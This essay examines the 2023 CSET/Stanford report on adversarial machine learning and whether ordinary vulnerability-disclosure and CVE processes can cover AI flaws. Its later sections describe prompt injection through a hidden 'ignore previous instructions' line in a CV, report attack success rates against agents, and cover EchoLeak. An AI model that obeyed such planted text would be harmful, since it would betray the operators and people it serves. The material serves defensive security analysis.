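# The 2023 CSET and Stanford report on adversarial machine learning, cybersecurity and legal liability

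## The workshop, the report and what expert agreement can show

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately attack machine-learning systems (software that learns its behaviour from data) and how others can defend them. An attacker may make an image classifier misread a photograph by altering it too slightly for a human to notice. Attackers may also plant corrupted examples in a model's training data, or extract private records by querying a finished model. In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center held a workshop of experts. Its purpose was to compare such weaknesses with ordinary software flaws and to ask whether the procedures for ordinary flaws could cover them too. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning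 and Cybersecurity* by Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), appeared the following April.

Seventeen people from policy research, law, industry and government signed the report. Five of them had organised the workshop: Micah Musser and Andrew Lohn of CSET, James Dempsey of Stanford, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, and Jonathan Spring, who moved from Carnegie Mellon University to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) between the workshop and publication. The others included staff of NVIDIA, DeepMind, the MITRE Corporation and the Defense Department's AI office, and a partner in a law firm that specialises in AI. Three more participants, from OpenAI, Meta and Harvard Law School, joined the discussion but did not help write the report.

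The 11 recommendations fall under four topics.

| Topic | Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extending cybersecurity | Builders and deployers of AI | 1.1 Use a risk management framework that covers security over the system's whole life |
| | Researchers, security staff, AI organisations | 1.2 Experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI vulnerabilities |
| | Adversarial machine learning specialists | 1.3 Consult people who work on AI bias and robustness |
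| 2. Sharing information | Deployers | 2.1 Set up arrangements for sharing information about threats |
| | Deployers | 2.2 Build a culture of security into every stage of development |
| | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2.3 Prioritise transparency |
| 3. Legal status | US agencies with authority over cybersecurity | 3.1 Clarify how AI security fits their existing rules |
| | Lawmakers, by implication | 3.2 Leave anti-hacking laws as they are for now |
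| 4. Research | Adversarial machine learning researchers and security staff | 4.1 Collaborate more closely |
| | Public funders of AI research | 4.2 Give security more weight, and pay for open-source tools |
| | Government policymakers | 4.3 Go beyond writing standards, and provide test beds or enable audits |

Most of these recommendations call for changes in habits and procedures. None calls for a new statute, and the participants also declined to recommend general legislation on liability. Many of the other recommendations depend on recommendation 1.2. The participants thought the existing processes for handling software flaws, though not designed for AI, were probably broad enough to cover many types of AI vulnerability, and they saw no reason to create a separate set for AI.

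### How an ordinary flaw gets fixed

A flaw in Google's Pixel phones was going through that process while the workshop met. David Schütz, who found it, describes the discovery in *Accidental $70k Google Pixel Lock Screen Bypass* (2022), published under the name xdavidhu. Schütz had forgotten his SIM card's PIN, entered three wrong ones, and had to unblock the card with a longer code and choose a new PIN. The phone then behaved oddly. When he experimented the next day, he found that anyone holding a locked Pixel could insert their own SIM card, go through the same steps, and reach the owner's home screen without a fingerprint or passcode.

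Schütz reported this to Google on 13 June 2022. In the correspondence reproduced in xdavidhu's *Patch Advisory* (2022), the Android security team replied 37 minutes later and asked Schütz to keep the report confidential while it investigated. It also explained that when it confirms a flaw, it usually rates the severity, develops an update, assigns a number, shares the fix privately with other makers of Android phones, publishes a bulletin, and pays a reward if one is due. After a month, Google classed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one that its engineers had been unable to reproduce. In September the trick still worked on a fully updated phone, and Schütz announced a plan to publish on 15 October. Google answered that it had already built the October release. Schütz eventually decided to wait about 20 more days rather than expose a live bug. Google released the fix in the November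 security update and paid $70,000. The public record of the flaw, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2022-20465 (GCVE-0-2022-20465)* (2022), dates from 8 November.

Security people call this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder tells the vendor first and the public later, usually once a fix exists. According to CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon that wrote a guide to the practice, announcing a problem without a fix can give attackers an advantage until one arrives. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* distinguishes the finder, the reporter, the vendor, the deployer who must install the fix, and sometimes a coordinator who mediates. One party can hold several of these roles. Schütz was both finder and reporter, and a cloud company may be both vendor and deployer of the same product.

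The number in the record's title comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier. Dempsey and Grotto point out in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a working paper of November 2021, that when a contract obliges a supplier to patch all known vulnerabilities, people often take that to mean everything with a CVE number. A flaw without a number can easily be overlooked. The workshop wanted AI flaws to be included in the programme, but it has since come under strain. Dempsey and Grotto reported about 18,000 new entries a year, while the count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Abdullahi in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). In September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of the data. Outside experts were sceptical because the plan did not address the problem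 of software identifiers and lacked baseline metrics, according to Starks in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026).

A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability from the product. The Pixel's software had a function that dismissed whichever security screen was on top. When the SIM component called it to close the SIM screen, an accident of timing caused it to close the lock screen. Google's engineers rewrote the function so that the caller must specify which type of screen to dismiss, and nothing happens if a different type is showing. Remediation is a wider term for getting rid of a vulnerability, whether by patching or by taking the system out of use. Mitigation leaves the vulnerability in place but makes exploitation rarer or less harmful. As a mitigation for people who could not update, Schütz's advisory suggested turning the phone off before leaving it unattended,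 which keeps the encrypted data out of reach.

These distinctions matter a good deal for AI, where a patch may not exist, but Musser and colleagues complain that machine-learning engineers do not generally make them. Policy writers don't fully agree on the terms either. Dempsey and Grotto count a decision not to deploy a system as mitigation, while the 2023 report classes decommissioning as remediation. This account follows the later usage.

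Musser and colleagues follow CERT/CC in defining a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. The cause may be a defect, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between systems. An AI vulnerability is a vulnerability in an AI system, which includes more than the AI model. The model is only the set of mathematical parameters that training produces, while the system also includes sensors, hardware, hand-written rules and the software that prepares the input. If a photo-recognition product shrinks each picture before classifying it, and an attacker can exploit the shrinking, the weakness is outside the model but is still an AI vulnerability under this definition. The category therefore includes flaws that a programmer could fix quickly as well as flaws that follow from how the model learned,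 which makes it easier to defend the claim that existing processes can handle "many types" of AI vulnerability.

### The working paper behind the workshop

The central idea was older than the workshop. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, had explored how vulnerability management might adapt to machine learning, and in particular whether machine learning flaws could receive CVE numbers. They saw benefits and several obstacles, including ownership. A particular trained model usually has an identifiable owner to whom problems can be reported, but many weaknesses belong to a general, widely used learning method that has no owner. They made no strong recommendation.

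Dempsey and Grotto went further, arguing that the existing practice of finding, reporting and managing vulnerabilities already covers AI. Computer security traditionally protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and attacks on AI can threaten all three. Attacks that extract training data from a model breach confidentiality. Poisoned data and doctored inputs damage integrity, because the system returns wrong answers. An operator who can no longer trust those answers may have to switch the system off, which is a loss of availability. Dempsey and Grotto therefore saw no need to settle every question about CVE numbering before applying the existing practice to AI.

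From this they concluded that governments should not make AI security a separate track with its own rules and offices, and should presume that AI risks extend the risks of other digital technology until someone shows otherwise. Dempsey discussed a problem with this position in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). If AI is just software, cybersecurity rules already cover it and need not mention it, but people had treated AI as separate for so long that many would not realise the rules applied to them. Dempsey proposed naming AI expressly in existing policies, at least in the short run. For instance, CISA could state that its directive requiring federal agencies to accept vulnerability reports extends to AI systems.

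Dempsey and Grotto also saw that the analogy was weakest on fixes. Coordinated disclosure assumes that a vendor can produce a fix given enough time, but nobody knew how to fix many machine learning weaknesses, so a vendor might be no better off however long the researcher kept quiet. They expected mitigation to be a larger part of the work than with ordinary software, and thought that not deploying the system at all would more often be the right decision. The 2023 report repeats this point as one of four differences between AI and software vulnerabilities.

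### What the agreement is worth

Musser and colleagues say that a majority of the workshop's participants endorsed their recommendations. They add that the individual authors hold a wide range of views and do not necessarily endorse each one. They do not report how many people attended, how the organisers chose whom to invite or any vote counts, so a reader cannot tell whether a given recommendation had a bare majority or near-unanimous support. The wording gives a rough idea of how much support some proposals had. Participants widely supported telling people when a high-risk AI system is making decisions about them, but disagreed about how much further transparency should go. They reached no consensus on whether coordinated disclosure needs changing for flaws that no one can patch.

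The workshop was not an independent test of the 2021 argument. Grotto directed the Stanford programme that co-hosted it, and Dempsey was an organiser. So were Spring and Siva Kumar, both of whom Dempsey and Grotto thank for detailed comments on the working paper. It is therefore not very surprising that the workshop favoured extending existing processes. People from Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Defense Department also put their names to the result, which is some evidence for it, since organisations like theirs would have to run the extended processes and they had good reason to object to unworkable ones. But this is one line of thought gaining supporters, which is weaker evidence than two groups reaching the same conclusion independently.

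The report acknowledges that its factual basis was thin. It says attacks on AI had mostly taken place in research settings, with some evidence of attacks by real-world hackers, and that public databases held only a handful of deliberate incidents. It adds that those databases might mislead, because detecting an attack on a model can take expertise that many security teams lack, and a company that does detect one may prefer to keep it quiet. The short list of incidents therefore doesn't show whether attacks were rare or were common but mostly undetected or undisclosed.

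The earlier literature, including the 2021 paper, had cited mostly academic studies, so Dempsey asked the workshop whether AI in real use was vulnerable to malicious compromise or whether the concern was merely theoretical. Dempsey (2023) recounts in *Addressing the Security Risks of AI*, an article for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, that the participants from industry and government all agreed the problem was real. Some pointed out that digital systems have so many other weaknesses that attackers did not yet favour AI as a way in. All expected attacks to become more frequent as AI spread. Dempsey describes the group as "a cautious crew" with no wish to raise false alarms.

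The participants' answer is decent evidence on the specific question they were asked. Some of them were employed to attack their own companies' models, and they may well have known of weaknesses that no public database records. Companies that sell AI also have no obvious motive to call it insecure. The answer can be discounted somewhat, because security specialists have an interest in others taking security seriously, and because a question that opens with "is there any doubt" encourages agreement, especially from an organiser who has already published on the subject. Still, the builders and users of AI all said yes, so the concern is hard to dismiss as one that only academics hold.

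Expert agreement that AI systems are vulnerable does not show how often they are attacked. Measuring that requires counting attacks and comparing the total with the number of systems in use. Expert agreement is even less help in deciding whether a remedy works. The participants were well placed to predict that CVE and coordinated disclosure could be extended to AI, but their forecast still needs to be checked against what happened when researchers reported AI flaws and vendors had to respond.

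The forecast is also older than the report's date suggests. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after the workshop. The report mentions it only in an endnote, about users who traded prompts that made it ignore its safety guidelines. The examples in the main text involve fooled image and voice recognition, poisoned datasets and reconstructed private data. Dempsey, writing in April 2023, reasonably saw the rapid progress since the workshop as a reason for more urgency. But when the participants judged that existing processes would probably suffice, they were thinking mainly of systems that classify and recommend, and the public did not yet have a general-purpose chatbot.

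## Technical evidence on whether AI flaws differ from ordinary software flaws

Whether existing security processes can handle AI depends partly on how AI systems fail. Musser and colleagues describe four ways AI flaws differ from ordinary software flaws.

The Pixel flaw was in a function that a programmer had written, so another programmer could find and rewrite it. Training produces the corresponding part of an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's answers fit its examples. A weakness can arise from the way the training method and a particular dataset interact, and engineers often can't predict it until training is over. Testing can't find every weakness, because photographs and sentences can vary in more ways than anyone could try.

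A model has no faulty line of code to rewrite, so patching it often means retraining it. Retraining can be expensive, can make the model perform worse on non-adversarial inputs, and rarely comes with any guarantee against new weaknesses. For some flaws, it may not be feasible. Musser and colleagues make an exception for many flaws in the software around the model, which a familiar fix such as input filtering may resolve.

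Some AI flaws are also short-lived or specific to one device. A company that keeps retraining its model on fresh data may unknowingly remove one weakness and introduce another. If a phone's face recognition adapts to its owner, an image that fools one phone may not fool another, and a defence may also work on only some phones. With ordinary software, a security team can check version numbers to see who is exposed, but that doesn't work in these cases.

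It is often unclear what counts as a flaw. Researchers call an input an adversarial example when someone has altered it to make a system err. Sunglasses can also defeat a facial recognition system, but the wearer may be hiding from the camera or just shielding their eyes from the sun. The picture is the same either way, so nobody can tell an attack from normal use by looking at the input alone.

Like Dempsey and Grotto, Musser and colleagues therefore expect more reliance on mitigation and more systems left online despite known flaws. They add that system administrators already leave vulnerable software running when patching is too much trouble. In a footnote, they reject the idea that vulnerabilities in deep learning, the dominant form of machine learning, are "different in kind" from other vulnerabilities. For this reason, they recommend extending existing processes rather than replacing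 them.

### Evidence from before the chatbots

Much of the list came from earlier work. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a CSET brief published four months before the workshop, argued that machine learning flaws are harder to patch and can be specific to one user. Its best evidence concerned image classifiers, which subtle noise patterns easily trick. In a competition to fix this weakness, the winning defence lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79 to 62 percent and required additional training on over a billion images. The same types of alteration still fooled the classifier more than half the time.

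Lohn and Hoffman's other example is a bug that OpenAI discovered affecting GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020. OpenAI could have corrected the dataset and retrained the model, but decided that the bug was not critical enough to justify spending an estimated $4.6 million. Lohn and Hoffman do not describe the bug as a security vulnerability, so the episode is good evidence that retraining was expensive, but weaker evidence of what a vendor would do about a dangerous flaw.

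The brief also gives some of the best reasons to doubt that AI is a special case. Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in computer hardware, and their fixes arrived slowly and made machines run slower. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service hard because the service relied on old Windows XP systems for which no patch was available. Security teams had faced flaws that could not be patched, or whose patches hurt performance, well before they dealt with machine learning. Lohn and Hoffman expected such cases to become far more common.

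Lohn, who helped organise the workshop, called these flaws "often fundamentally different" in 2022 and not different in kind a year later. The change is a little odd, but the two positions are close in practice. The 2022 brief also recommended adapting existing disclosure practice, with more attention to mitigations and to warning users as well as vendors.

Lohn and Hoffman thought demonstration attacks on machine learning were too unreliable to be much use to real attackers. A pattern painted on a missile launcher, for instance, has to fool the camera in every frame and from every angle. Their claim no longer holds up well because attackers can target language models with text, which isn't affected by angles or lighting.

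### A hidden sentence in a CV

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that the model treats as an instruction against the operator's wishes. Security specialists often compare it to SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a language model to screen job applicants. The recruiter's software instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and then adds the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

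SQL injection starts in the same way. Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a name, a visitor can type a piece of SQL that changes what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program gives the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the name separately, and the database engine treats anything in the slot as a value and never runs it.

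A language model has no such slot. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends, or train the model to give the recruiter's words priority. Both make the attack harder, but they only influence the prediction, whereas the database engine enforces a rule. Filters that look for known phrases are less effective, since an attacker can always rephrase.

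Complete separation would also defeat the purpose of the product. A database can store a name without acting on its content, but the recruiter wants the content of the CV to affect the score. An applicant who openly writes "I would be an excellent choice" is also trying to affect the score, and is doing nothing wrong. The sunglasses example raises a similar difficulty.

Musser and colleagues remark in an endnote that the usual methods of keeping input apart from code do not generally seem to work for AI. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be, and that an organisation which cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job. This argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future model that keeps input and code apart.

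### How far defences reduced the risk by 2026

Most recent measurements concern agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, a browser or a command line. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

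Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers seldom can, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Still, a rate of half a percent is not negligible when attempts cost almost nothing, since a thousand attempts would produce about five successes.

The competition results also weaken the claim that flaws are specific to one copy of a model. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, though participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model to another, which may have inflated the figure. Even so, a weakness shared by several vendors is easier for a security team to track than one that differs from phone to phone, but it also exposes more people at once.

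Simple defences can make attacks much less successful. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models, many of them old or small, on 40 long tasks and found that attacks succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average. On a subset of cases where attacks succeeded especially often, stricter instructions in the prompt cut the rate from 58.2 to 14.3 percent, although some models also became less useful. Separate filtering programs lowered it only to about 44 percent.

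Anthropic published newer figures for its model Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The safeguards in the last column include probes, which flag anything in a tool's output that looks like a planted instruction. For browsing, they also include a filter that blocks risky actions.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | What the figure measures | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks | Chance of success within 15 tries | 1.0% | – |
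| Coding, older attack program | Share of attempts that succeed | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attack program | Share of attempts that succeed | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Share of attempts that succeed | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | Share of attempts that succeed | 2.64% | 0% |

On the fixed set, attacks succeeded within 15 tries 9.2 percent of the time against the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most other companies' models. The rate for Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, was 6.5 percent. Vendors now replace their models so often that the cost of retraining matters less than it did for GPT-3, and a new release can be much more resistant than the last.

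The coding results are less reassuring. Gray Swan built both attack programs and tuned them on the same 40 scenarios it then used for the test, which favors the attacker. The stronger program had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. With the probes running, it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, given 200 tries at each. When Fable 5.1 ran without probes, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a filter flags a request as possible hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the filter determined which model answered each request, so the two groups are not directly comparable, and customers get both models together in any case.

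A low score therefore depends heavily on the attacker. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its hopeful headline on an earlier Anthropic test in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In the September coding tests on Opus 5 without probes, the older attack program succeeded in 2.68 percent of its attempts and the stronger one in 90.93 percent. The browser result may well hold up, but Anthropic had developed the attacks in its September browser test against an older model, and a zero from such a test does not show that the flaw is fixed. In vulnerability management terms, all of these defenses are mitigations, some of them very good.

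### The case for treating AI as ordinary software

These figures do little to weaken the view that the mechanism doesn't matter, only whether somebody has violated a security property. Dempsey and Grotto's argument rests on this view. In the recruiter's case, a candidate has chosen their own score, which the recruiter did not intend to allow. That is a loss of integrity whether the cause is a database command or a predicted token, and the recruiter's security team can record it, judge its severity and warn others without knowing anything about tokens.

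CISA, which Spring had joined after the workshop, took this position in August 2023. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring argue that AI is a type of software and that its makers should start by applying the security practices they have neglected. They also argue that an attacker who wants to change a model's output can often do so by breaking into the underlying system. Someone with access to the recruiter's records, for example, could raise a score without fooling the model. Lai and Spring think that weaknesses specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. CISA has since presented AI red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as part of established software evaluation.

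Lai and Spring acknowledge that differences remain. They call inputs designed to cause misclassification "practically different" from the familiar problem of checking input, even if the two are similar in concept. This seems right. The analogy with ordinary software is strong for finding, reporting and ranking flaws, which depend little on a flaw's mechanism. The disagreement is about repair, which depends on it heavily. The argument that attackers would go after the underlying system first is also weaker for prompt injection than for the attacks Lai and Spring had in mind, since the candidate with the doctored CV needs no access to the system when the recruiter has asked for the document.

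Ordinary security practice does offer a way to use a component that cannot be trusted, which is to limit what it can do. Suppose the recruiter's system can also read other applicants' files and send email. A hidden sentence might then cause it to send those files to a stranger. If the developer removes its ability to send email, the model may be just as easy to manipulate, but it cannot send the files. David C recommends fixed safeguards of this sort, which do not rely on the model's judgement, and repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is reading someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the recruiter's system could not open other applicants' files while reading a stranger's CV.

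Such limits contain the side effects of a flaw but don't prevent a wrong answer. The candidate in the example wanted a high score, and the system must be able to produce scores, so the recruiter needs a person to check the result, or a different tool. The same applies to the image classifiers that the workshop mostly had in mind, because their only output is a judgement. Protection can also reduce performance. According to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026), a safeguard for groups of agents that pass work to one another stopped every attack in one test. In another test, the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than they did with safeguards on each agent separately.

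### The research base and the call for test beds

Musser and colleagues criticized both the amount and the focus of research on adversarial machine learning. By some counts, they write, it made up less than 1 percent of academic AI research, though this figure is rough because it comes from a CSET study of AI safety, a field that only partly overlaps with AI security. Their more telling criticism was that researchers had concentrated on adversarial examples and often assumed an attacker could alter individual pixels of an image on its way into the system, which few real attackers can do. They thought working more closely with cybersecurity specialists would direct attention to likelier threats.

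Participants also saw a shortage of security tools. One said that a developer can add a model to a product in two lines of code, while "adding defenses can take hundreds." Popular programming libraries offered hundreds of model designs but little support for common defences, and some defaults for processing images were insecure. The report therefore recommends public funding for open-source security tools.

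The report also asked governments to go beyond writing standards and provide test beds or enable audits, since developers cannot determine from general guidance whether a particular model is secure. Musser and colleagues suggested choosing a few high-risk scenarios and building tools that vendors could use to probe their own models. One precedent was the National Institute of Standards and Technology's continuing voluntary test of facial recognition products. Another was GARD, a project sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which produced a virtual test bed, a toolbox and a dataset for evaluating defences.

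Work on standards continued in November 2023, when CISA (2023) and its British counterpart released guidelines for secure AI development, backed by 23 cybersecurity organisations. The Gray Swan competition is closer to what the workshop's participants wanted. Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States collaborated on it and received the full data. Dziemian and colleagues released the testing software openly but published only a small part of the attacks. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and Anthropic's fixed set of attacks comes from these rounds. Nguyen and colleagues have also published their code.

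The attacks in these tests are also more realistic than altered pixels, because participants hide text in emails, code comments and web pages, where an outsider could plausibly put it. But the competition falls short of an audit, because a private company runs it with sponsorship from AI developers whose models it tests, and taking part is voluntary. A large collection of attacks also doesn't guarantee broad coverage. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may consist of the same attack repeated many times.

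## Vulnerability records and vendor policies: how AI flaws are disclosed

The workshop's participants expected ordinary disclosure to work for AI, but they had very few examples. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a machine learning model in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of flaws with CVE numbers. The entry concerned Proofpoint's email filter. An attacker could query the filter to build a copy of its model, then use the copy to get past the original. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee explain in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) that Proofpoint's system had returned the model's exact output and set no limit on queries. The company responded by giving out less information, so it did not need to retrain the model.

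Two collections of incidents also contained few relevant cases. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI, had 15 case studies. Only one, in which users poisoned the data that Microsoft's chatbot Tay was learning from, resembled a standard type of attack outside the laboratory. The AI Incident Database, which relies on public reports, tagged four incidents as deliberate. One was clearly a poisoning attack on an image algorithm. The others were the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, a blockchain security incident, and a deepfake made to warn the public about deepfakes.

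Musser and colleagues thought the ATLAS list was probably a "severe undercount". Several participants said that AI flaws attract more publicity than ordinary ones, which gives companies a reason to hide them or not look for them. No one systematically tracked AI models, datasets and their weaknesses, so it was hard to tell how many vulnerable systems were in use.

Musser and colleagues recommended that deployers set up trusted channels for sharing threat information. A public database can collect known failures, but a company is unlikely to post evidence of an ongoing attack. Participants from industry and government said that regular exchanges would help them, but that bureaucracy, policy and culture were obstacles.

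Both collections have grown since. An updated version of *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) counted 31 ATLAS case studies and more than 1,000 entries in the AI Incident Database by June 2025. Most of the database entries concern other kinds of harm, so the second figure is a poor measure of attacks. The CVE list is a better test of whether the ordinary process can handle AI flaws.

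### Which flaws get a CVE number

Spring and colleagues had used a thought experiment to explore this question, asking what would change if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers. Much security work depends on these numbers. Scanning tools, for example, typically identify which version of a program a computer is running and look up the matching CVE entries, so they will miss flaws that have no entry.

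Bugs in machine learning software were already getting CVE numbers in the usual way. The difficult cases were flaws in a particular trained model and flaws in a learning method that many models share. A CVE entry from 2004 is a precedent for numbering a shared method. It covers a weakness in MD5, a widely used way of computing a short fingerprint of a file, rather than in any one product that used it. The programme's rules also allow a single number for a communication protocol if there is no secure way to use it. Such a number indicates that the protocol's designers are responsible for the repair, but a learning method often has no owner to take responsibility.

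NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models in most cases. NVIDIA believes a CVE should identify a specific weakness that somebody can fix. In its view, a model that misreads an altered image or reveals its training data is behaving as trained models do, and a CVE would only repeat that such models are susceptible. NVIDIA instead faults applications that give strangers unlimited access or fail to check inputs and outputs. It compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the website that passes on the attacker's command is at fault. NVIDIA allows a possible exception when someone has poisoned a model's training data to implant a hidden trigger, because the flaw then belongs to one identifiable file and a CVE might help people avoid it.

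Part of NVIDIA's argument is weak. The MD5 entry shows that the CVE programme can assign a number to a weakness that many products share. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, a difference that might matter to a buyer. But a CVE entry is a poor way to convey a success rate, and an entry covering all language models would apply to every user without identifying a safer version. NVIDIA's stronger point is that a CVE number is most useful when it identifies a product that someone can change.

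The CVE programme's AI Working Group had drafted a playbook by October 2025 on when flaws in AI products should receive CVE numbers, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The playbook covers prompt injection and bugs in how programs load model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in the applications rather than the models.

The EchoLeak vulnerability suits this approach well. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe it as a severe prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An outsider could obtain a company's data by sending a single email, without anyone at the company clicking on anything. The flaw has an ordinary CVE number, CVE-2025-32711. Because it affected a named product and caused a clear loss of confidentiality, the CVE programme could record it without deciding whether the underlying language model was defective.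 Most of the remedies that Reddy and Gujral propose are also changes around the model, such as better filters and tighter control over what data the assistant can reach.

A similar flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code, could let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private discussion, according to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The record, CVE-2024-3303, lists the affected versions, so customers can check in the usual way whether they are exposed. The list of software weaknesses that accompanies CVE now also has a category for this kind of flaw. Each number identifies a particular way that planted instructions could do damage, but does not imply that the underlying model stopped obeying them.

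CVE records of AI flaws are no longer rare, though their number depends on the definition. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 and found that roughly 2,000 (1.57 percent) were relevant to AI. Two thirds of these were traditional flaws in the software that AI depends on. The remaining third, about 670 entries, involved the kinds of attack studied in adversarial machine learning, and their recent growth began in 2024. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites a count by the security company Trend Micro of more than 2,100 AI-related entries in 2025 alone. The two counts probably differ mainly in what they treat as "AI-related". Even on Maugeri's narrower count, the CVE programme has recorded far more AI flaws than the single one that Musser and colleagues found, which supports their forecast that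 it could accommodate such flaws.

By 2026 the programme's more urgent problem was AI that finds flaws in other software. More than 700 people registered for a forum in July, and the CVE Program's notes (2026) deal almost entirely with this subject. Some participants had seen the volume of reports rise tenfold or more, and many complained of duplicates and false alarms. The group did not clearly agree on how far the programme should change. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that officials are interested in closer ties with AI companies, but largely as finders of flaws. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which these companies may assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models discover in other suppliers' products. If the supplier does not already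 work with a numbering authority, the AI company must notify the supplier and wait 72 hours.

Vendors have considerable control over which flaws are recorded as vulnerabilities. Under the rules that Spring and colleagues quote, an issue must count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. In other cases, the organisation that assigns identifying numbers to vulnerabilities has some discretion, and many vendors assign these numbers for their own products.

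### What vendors agree to consider

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They took the vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and searched for each company's disclosure policy. They found 168 documents, ranging from full policies to little more than a contact address. For vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws, they traced changes from 2018 to 2025.

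Researchers found no disclosure channel for 36 percent of the vendors, and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Among the companies that supply the models, 48 percent mentioned AI flaws and only 8 percent lacked a channel. Most of the attention to AI flaws is recent. Seven companies changed their policies on AI in 2023, and at least twenty did so in 2024.

Policies that name particular types of flaw treat them very differently. In the table below, "jailbreaking" means using prompts to get around a model's safety rules, and "hallucination" means made-up information in a model's output.

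| Type of flaw | Mentions as in scope | Mentions as out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on so few policies that one more vendor accepting reports of jailbreaks would raise that rate from 27 to 36 percent. They also cover only the policies that mention each type of flaw, so 71 percent is not the share of all AI vendors that accept reports of prompt injection. The overall pattern is still fairly clear. Vendors accept reports of flaws that expose data or their own intellectual property, and often reject complaints about a model's output.

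Eight vendors excluded flaws without a demonstrable security impact, and seven said that the behaviour was expected of a model. Five cited results that nobody could reliably reproduce, and four considered the risk low. Only two excluded flaws because they were impossible to patch. Google says that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", but adds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Musser and colleagues had expected the difficulty of patching to put the most strain on disclosure, but in their written policies vendors more often question whether there is a security flaw to report.

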